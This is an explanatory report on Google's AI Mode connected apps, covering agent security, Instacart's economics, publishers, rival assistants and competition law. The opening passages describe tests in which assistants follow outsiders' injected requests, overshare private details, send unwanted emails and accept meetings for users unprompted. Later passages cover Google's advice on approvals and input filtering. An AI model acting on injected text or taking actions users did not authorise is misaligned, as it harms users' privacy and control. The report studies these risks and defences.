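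Many of the traps involved no attacker and tested whether the assistant would misread its own user or share too much, so these rates don't measure prompt injection alone. Wajo designed the test and sells the winning product. Still, the results suggest that a capable model with basic instructions will sometimes do what an outsider asks, and that the system around the model can prevent much of the harm.

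The guardrails helped mainly by stopping actions rather than improving the model's judgement. Olieslagers and colleagues found that Fo still decided to send much the same unwanted emails with its guardrails on. The guardrails held each message until Fo had asked the user, who could say no. They also removed many private details before delivery. But they worked only where Wajo had planned for the problem. For example, no guardrail stopped Fo from accepting meetings on the user's behalf, and it did so as readily as before.

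#### Google's published defences

Google's most detailed public advice is for developers who build their own agents. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* distinguishes agents that need a person to approve each action from those that act alone. Approval reduces the risk, but people who trust the agent too much may approve a harmful action without checking it. An agent that acts alone depends entirely on its programming and is vulnerable to prompt injection.

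The same guide warns about tools that look helpful but secretly intercept data. Google Cloud advises developers to investigate where a tool comes from, allow only the tools they need and check the list regularly for additions. It also recommends scanning all inputs and outputs with a filter such as Google's Model Armor.

Google requires developers to check prompts and responses for malicious content and prompt injection when they use its Workspace MCP servers, which connect agents to products such as Gmail. They can use Model Armor or their own method, as long as they document it so that users can accept the risk.

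AI Mode may have similar protections, since Google is unlikely to require more of outside developers than of its own search engine. But this guidance doesn't cover AI Mode, so we can't learn from it which filters Google uses there or how many attacks they stop.

### How far the safeguards help

People who use connected apps in AI Mode have three main protections. They can review what AI Mode has prepared, they pay in the app itself, and Google reviews apps before they become available.

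Reviewing the cart works best for catching obvious mistakes, such as far too much rice. Missing items are harder to spot because the user has to remember what should be there, and an allergen may appear only on the product's label. The user also can't tell whether another app would have been cheaper, because they never see that app's cart.

People may check less carefully as they get used to the feature. Someone whose first ten carts were right has less reason to check every item in the eleventh, and Google Cloud warns about this kind of trust. Android Central tells readers to verify everything the AI has done, which is sensible but takes back some of the time AI Mode saves. For a routine shop, it's probably enough to compare the cart with the recipe and look at the total, but an allergy is a good reason to read every label.

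Paying in Instacart is a stronger protection because it doesn't depend on AI Mode working correctly. Hostile text could cause AI Mode to add expensive oil to the cart, but AI Mode couldn't complete the order if it has no way to pay. This safeguard doesn't apply to purchases inside AI Mode through Google's checkout.

Payment comes too late to protect private information, though. If a request to Canva includes an address from the user's calendar, Canva has received it before the user sees a draft. One solution is to hold a risky request and ask the user first, as Fo's guardrails do, but this means more interruptions. Even when the user wanted the action, they had to reply to Fo 0.42 times per run on average, compared with 0.06 to 0.19 times for the models with basic instructions. AI Mode could interrupt users less by asking only when a request contains personal details that the user didn't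 type.

Google's review should help most against dishonest apps. Google can check who the developer is, test the tools and reject false descriptions, which an ordinary user could hardly do. It has given little public detail about the review, so it's hard to tell how thorough it is. The review also can't catch hostile text that reaches an honest app after approval, such as in a new product listing or event description. To catch that, Google would need to screen the app's replies while people are using it.

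How much protection people need depends on the app. With the three launch apps, most failures would mean an unwanted grocery item, an ugly flyer or a bad playlist, all of which the user can fix. An app that handles credit records could expose information, and checking the result afterwards wouldn't undo that.

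## What the change means for app makers, websites and competition

Before connected apps, someone planning a barbecue might have searched Google for recipes, opened a few pages and then looked for the ingredients on Instacart. With Instacart linked, they can compare recipes and fill the cart without leaving AI Mode. Instacart gets a nearly complete order, but the shopper may never visit the recipe sites.

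Instacart can benefit from the change because it earns money when people order groceries, wherever they fill their carts. A recipe site usually earns money from ads on its pages, so it needs people to visit.

### What an app maker gains and gives up

App makers mainly gain customers who start in Search. Someone looking up a risotto recipe may not have been thinking about grocery delivery, and AI Mode can offer to link Instacart at that moment. Canva could similarly gain people who need one flyer and have never used a design tool.

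The main drawback for app makers is that people browse less in their apps. Instacart decides what people see in its own app before checkout, so it can suggest a dessert or promote a new brand of crisps. Someone who arrives from AI Mode with a full cart sees less of this. Canva and YouTube Music probably lose less, because people still do a lot in those apps after they arrive. Editing a flyer in Canva gives the company a chance to sell its paid plan, and a playlist can keep someone in YouTube Music for hours.

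App makers keep some direct contact with customers. Instacart still takes the payment, so it has the customer's order, delivery address and contact details. On the platform Google opened in October, developers also keep control of their branding, with verified logos and authenticated accounts, according to Begeek's *Google étend les applications connectées à Gemini et à Search* (2026).

Walmart's experience with ChatGPT suggests that retailers benefit a lot from handling checkout themselves. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that Walmart began offering about 200,000 products through ChatGPT's Instant Checkout in November 2025. Instant Checkout's conversion rate (the share of shoppers who buy) was roughly a third of the rate among people who clicked through to Walmart's website.

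Walmart ended the pilot and chose to put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Shoppers sign in to their Walmart account, sync their cart and pay in Walmart's own system, much as Instacart customers do after using AI Mode.

The comparison wasn't an experiment, and people who click through to a shop's website may already be more determined to buy, so the gap probably overstates how much the chat checkout put shoppers off. But Walmart could see its own sales data and still decided to leave.

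### Instacart's commercial position

Kundu, Instacart's chief technology officer, argues that the company should be wherever people start shopping. Kundu says Instacart can "build it once" because the same stock data and product catalogue work behind every assistant.

Chris Rogers, Instacart's chief executive, made a similar case in the *Q2 2026 Maplebear Inc Earnings Call* (2026). When Brian Pitz, an analyst at BMO Capital Markets, asked what the Gemini and AI Mode connections would do for the business, Rogers called them "an incremental demand channel", meaning a source of extra orders. Rogers said they could help more people start buying groceries online, but added that it was very early and there was nothing material to report yet.

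Instacart doesn't appear to have published any figures on orders from AI Mode, Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude. It handled 90.3 million orders in the second quarter, so even 900,000 from outside assistants would have been about 1% of the total. That quarter ended before the AI Mode launch and only a few weeks after the Gemini connection went live.

The closest available figure is for Instacart's own assistant. Rogers said orders placed with it are larger on average than the company's typical $115 order. Orders from AI Mode could be smaller, since Kundu expects people to keep doing their full weekly shop in the Instacart app.

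#### How much advertising is at stake

Instacart earns much of its revenue from brands that pay to put their products in front of shoppers. In the third quarter of 2026, its "advertising and other" revenue rose 23% from a year earlier to $331 million, about 30% of total revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Instacart ad revenue gains 23% to $331m in quarter before DoorDash deal*).

In *Meta's Muse Just Put Instacart's Grocery Empire on Notice*, Ehsan (2026) argues that AI agents threaten this income because paid placement only has value when a person is looking at the screen. If an assistant chooses which rice to buy, the shopper may never see the brand that paid to appear first.

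Instacart's third-quarter figures give a rough idea of what it could lose. Rijo calculates that advertising and other revenue came to $3.62 per order, which implies about 91.4 million orders. Transaction revenue was $764 million, or about $8.36 per order.

Suppose, as a worst case, that orders from AI Mode bring in no advertising revenue at all. Instacart then earns $8.36 from each order it wouldn't otherwise have received. It loses $3.62 on each order that the customer would have placed in its own app anyway. Out of 100 orders from AI Mode, about 30 would have to be new for Instacart to break even:

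- 30 new orders × $8.36 = about $251 gained
- 70 moved orders × $3.62 = about $253 lost

The real number could be lower because Instacart can still show ads at checkout. Instacart also makes the product recommendations itself, so it might be able to include sponsored products, though neither company has said whether these can appear in a cart that AI Mode fills. Some of the $3.62 also comes from sources other than ads in the Instacart app, such as advertising technology for grocers' websites.

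But the calculation uses revenue, and advertising is the more profitable part of the business, so Instacart would probably need a higher share of new orders to break even on profit.

So far there is no sign of damage. In September, Ehsan proposed checking whether growth in Instacart's advertising and other revenue would fall below the 15% to 18% the company had forecast for the third quarter. That revenue grew 23%. The result is reassuring for Instacart but inconclusive, because few people were ordering through outside assistants. Meta's agent, which prompted the article, launched only three weeks before the quarter ended.

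Instacart is also trying to sell ads that suit a conversation, a plan PYMNTS's *Instacart’s AI Assistant Turns Chitchat Into Cha-Ching* (2026) covered in August. In early December, the company said it was testing ads in its assistant, Clementine, for the first time, according to PYMNTS's *Instacart Tests Ads in AI Shopping Assistant Clementine* (2026). If the ads do well, Instacart will have another reason to want people to shop with Clementine instead of AI Mode.

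#### Grocers and DoorDash

Supermarkets can also connect to an assistant without Instacart. Albertsons launched a ChatGPT plugin for its Safeway stores in August, according to PYMNTS's *Albertsons Lets Safeway Customers Shop Using ChatGPT* (2026). Someone who always shops at Safeway could use that plugin and have little need for a service like Instacart that covers many chains.

Instacart may still earn something when grocers go direct. It sells them software, including the technology behind more than 380 grocery websites and an AI assistant that they can offer under their own name. It also has about 600,000 people who pick and deliver orders, which Ehsan considers its best defence. Ehsan worries more that people will get used to starting with an assistant and stop caring which company delivers the food, leaving Instacart as a low-margin utility.

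Instacart may face the change as part of DoorDash, which agreed in October 2026 to buy it for $17 billion (Moran, 2026, *DoorDash to buy Instacart for $17B*). Rijo notes that the sale may not close before 2028, and that until it closes Instacart needs DoorDash's approval for some kinds of new advertising deals.

The purchase could also reduce competition within AI Mode. DoorDash delivers groceries and has built its own grocery assistant, so it is an obvious candidate to become a rival connected app. After the sale, Instacart and DoorDash would have the same owner.

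### What happens to recipe sites and other publishers

eWeek describes the feature as an "invisible tollbooth". If AI Mode fills the Instacart cart, eWeek argues, the user will never visit the cooking blog that the recipe came from.

The critics are right that people will have less reason to open recipe pages, but "never" is too strong. Until now, a reader might have opened one to get the ingredient list for shopping. A connected app removes that reason, and AI Mode can also explain the cooking method. However, AI Mode links to web pages, and some people will want the photos, the comments or a cook they trust.

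No published study seems to have measured how connected apps affect visits to websites. The evidence on clicks is about AI Overviews rather than AI Mode.

In July 2025, the Pew Research Center published *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, a study based on browsing data that 900 US adults had agreed to share. The participants made 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, and about 18% of those produced an AI summary.

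| What people did | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a link inside the summary | 1% of visits | Not applicable |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

People clicked ordinary results about half as often when there was a summary. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of searches, such as questions, and people may click less on those anyway.

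Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, tried to deal with this problem by comparing changes over time across 300,000 keywords. Half of them triggered AI Overviews, and the other half were also searches for information but had no Overview. In an update published in February 2026, Ahrefs estimated that an AI Overview cut the click rate of the top-ranked page by 58%. This is better evidence of cause than Pew's comparison but weaker than an experiment, because the two groups of keywords could still differ in other ways.

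Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks from Search to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year, but she didn't publish the data. Even if the total is stable, recipe sites could be losing visits while forums or video sites gain them. The number of searches could also be rising while each one leads to fewer clicks.

These results may not carry over to AI Mode, which replaces the list of search results with a written answer and so could cause a larger loss of clicks. Connected apps probably add little to that loss for now, because they affect only people who link an app and then use it. Their effect on cooking sites could grow if many people start buying ingredients through them.

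#### Whether a publisher can become an app

Search Engine Journal describes inclusion among the connected apps as "a second visibility question" for businesses, in addition to their search ranking. It notes that Google's July announcement doesn't link the two. A site that ranks well may not have a connected app, and adding one doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

A US recipe site could apply to Google's developer platform and offer a tool that finds recipes, but it's less clear how the site would make money from it. A shop can give AI Mode its product list and earn money when somebody buys something, whereas a site funded by advertising would be giving away its recipes without the page views that earn it ad revenue.

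Subscriptions would fit better. A cooking service could ask paying members to link their accounts and then let AI Mode find their saved recipes. This could work for a well-known publisher, but few people are likely to pay for a small blog.

### How ChatGPT, Claude and Muse compare

ChatGPT and Claude already had outside apps when Google added them to its AI search in July. SiliconANGLE's *Google AI Mode gets more useful with Canva, Instacart and YouTube* (2026) presents the launch as a way to compete with both chatbots. In September, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced an agent that handles tasks such as email and shopping.

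| | Outside services arrived | Launch apps it shares with AI Mode | Where people pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Mode | July 2026 | Instacart, Canva and YouTube Music | In the connected app; some shops also sell through Google's own checkout |
| ChatGPT | October 2025 | Instacart and Canva | OpenAI ended its checkout initiative; a wallet for agents is open to some subscribers |
| Claude | A directory of connections opened in July 2025 | Instacart and Canva | Probably in Instacart, since its tools in Claude only search for products and manage the cart |
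| Muse | September 2026 | No Instacart partnership announced by 23 September | Through Shop Pay at shops that use Shopify |

Instacart reached ChatGPT in late 2025 and Claude in the first quarter of 2026, according to Ehsan. ChatGPT's apps also run on MCP, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026), so a company that can reuse its MCP server for ChatGPT depends less on Google.

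OpenAI also influences which apps people find. In the autumn it announced that ChatGPT would suggest an app during a conversation when the app could help with the task. Сизов (2026), in *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків*, gives ChatGPT's audience as 1.2 billion people a week. A company that can't get into AI Mode has another large assistant to try, but it may also struggle to be chosen there.

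#### Who takes the payment

By 11 November 2026, OpenAI had ended its checkout initiative and was focusing on helping people discover companies and products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026). Verified businesses can manage profiles in ChatGPT, and some US companies can use an AI agent there to answer customers' questions.

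Two days later, Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Face ID Approval for Agent Purchases* on a new wallet that OpenAI's agents can use to pay. The user approves each purchase, and the wallet uses tokenised cards, which replace the card number with a substitute. It opened first to eligible US ChatGPT Pro subscribers. OpenAI therefore hasn't given up on payments, even though its earlier checkout failed to keep Walmart.

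Muse goes further towards buying things for people. According to *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026), it makes its own plan for a task and carries it out once the user authorises it. A second agent, Sentinel, helps stop Muse from doing anything the user hasn't approved.

Albu (2026) reports in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* that Shopify opened its merchants' shops to Meta's Muse AI agent, while Amazon blocked it. Amazon can refuse because so many people already go straight to its website. A small shop that refused would risk losing orders to a competitor that the agent could use.

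Instacart cooperates with Google but keeps its own checkout, which is a reasonable compromise for now. It gets orders from people who start in Search and can still show them ads before they pay. If Google later asked it to accept payment in AI Mode, Instacart would have more to lose.

### Whether Google favours its own services

Google decides which apps appear in AI Mode, and it hasn't published its ranking rules or said whether it will charge fees. eWeek warned in July that the feature could become "another gate businesses must pass through to reach customers."

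Music is the best example for Google's critics. At launch, the only music app in AI Mode was Google's own YouTube Music, although the Gemini app already worked with Spotify. AI Mode still had no other music app at the end of October.

Apps that join AI Mode early could keep their lead, because AI Mode may default to the last app someone used for a task and because people build up a library in the apps they use. Someone who has saved ten playlists to YouTube Music has a reason to keep using it even if Spotify joins AI Mode later. Some of these users may go on to pay Google for a Premium subscription.

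There are innocent explanations too. Google could connect its own service without negotiating with another company, so it makes sense that YouTube Music came early. Spotify may not have wanted to join on the available terms, or may not have finished its integration. No public evidence shows that Google turned Spotify away.

Google can also point out that the Gemini app includes Google's direct competitors in several categories, including music, and that US developers can now apply to join Search. People can still open Spotify themselves.

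These points make it unlikely that Google plans to keep every rival out, but they don't fully explain why Search has fewer choices than the Gemini app. Google had already connected Spotify, Pandora and iHeartRadio to one of its AI products, so it had solved at least some of the technical and commercial problems.

YouTube Music being the only music app for a few months is weak evidence that Google treats rivals unfairly. The evidence would be much stronger if Google delayed a finished Spotify integration without a good reason. It would also matter if several music services joined and AI Mode still sent most requests that don't name an app to YouTube Music. Outsiders could test this by linking several music apps to new accounts with no history of using any of them, then asking for playlists without naming an app.

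Competition from other assistants only partly limits Google's power. A music service can also reach people through ChatGPT, but someone already using Google Search is unlikely to open another assistant just to make a playlist. Being available in other assistants may therefore not make up for being absent from AI Mode.

### What competition law covers

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly addressed connected apps in AI Mode. The most relevant rules come from the US case over Google Search and from the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law that limits how the largest online platforms can treat other businesses.

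#### The US search remedies

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser but barred exclusive deals for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. He also ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Google and the Justice Department both appealed in early 2026.

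These remedies mostly deal with how Google distributes its products and how rivals can improve theirs. A phone maker, for example, has more freedom to offer another company's assistant alongside Gemini. The remedies don't set a general rule for choosing between YouTube Music and Spotify inside AI Mode.

They could still help app makers indirectly. If rivals use Google's data to build better search products, a company that Google leaves out would have more places to find customers. This would take time, and it wouldn't help an app that depends on people who keep using Google.

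#### The Digital Markets Act

The DMA fits the complaint about music better. It prohibits a designated platform from ranking its own services more favourably than similar services from other companies, and requires its ranking terms to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. The European Commission designated Google Search under the law in September 2023.

In March 2025 the Commission told Google that, in its preliminary view, Search was breaking this rule. It said Google treated its own services, such as shopping and hotel booking, better than competitors' in the results. Google disagreed, arguing that the changes the Commission wanted would make Search worse for users and hurt European businesses.

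The dispute was about search results, so it doesn't settle whether choosing an app counts as ranking. The DMA's broad definition of ranking covers cases where a service presents only one result. This would support the argument that AI Mode "ranks" YouTube Music first when it sends a playlist request there. Google could reply that people have to link an app before using it, and that the choice of app then follows their own history.

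The DMA doesn't yet apply to this choice in practice, because connected apps in AI Mode were still available only in the US at the end of October. If Google brings the feature to the EU with its own music service as the only one included, the Commission would have a much clearer reason to look at it.

Publishers have a separate complaint about how Google uses their content in AI Overviews and AI Mode. The Commission opened an antitrust investigation into this in December 2025. It is examining whether Google pays publishers fairly and lets them refuse this use without losing their place in Search. The issue could affect a recipe site even if nobody links Instacart, because it concerns the answer that AI Mode writes before any app is involved.
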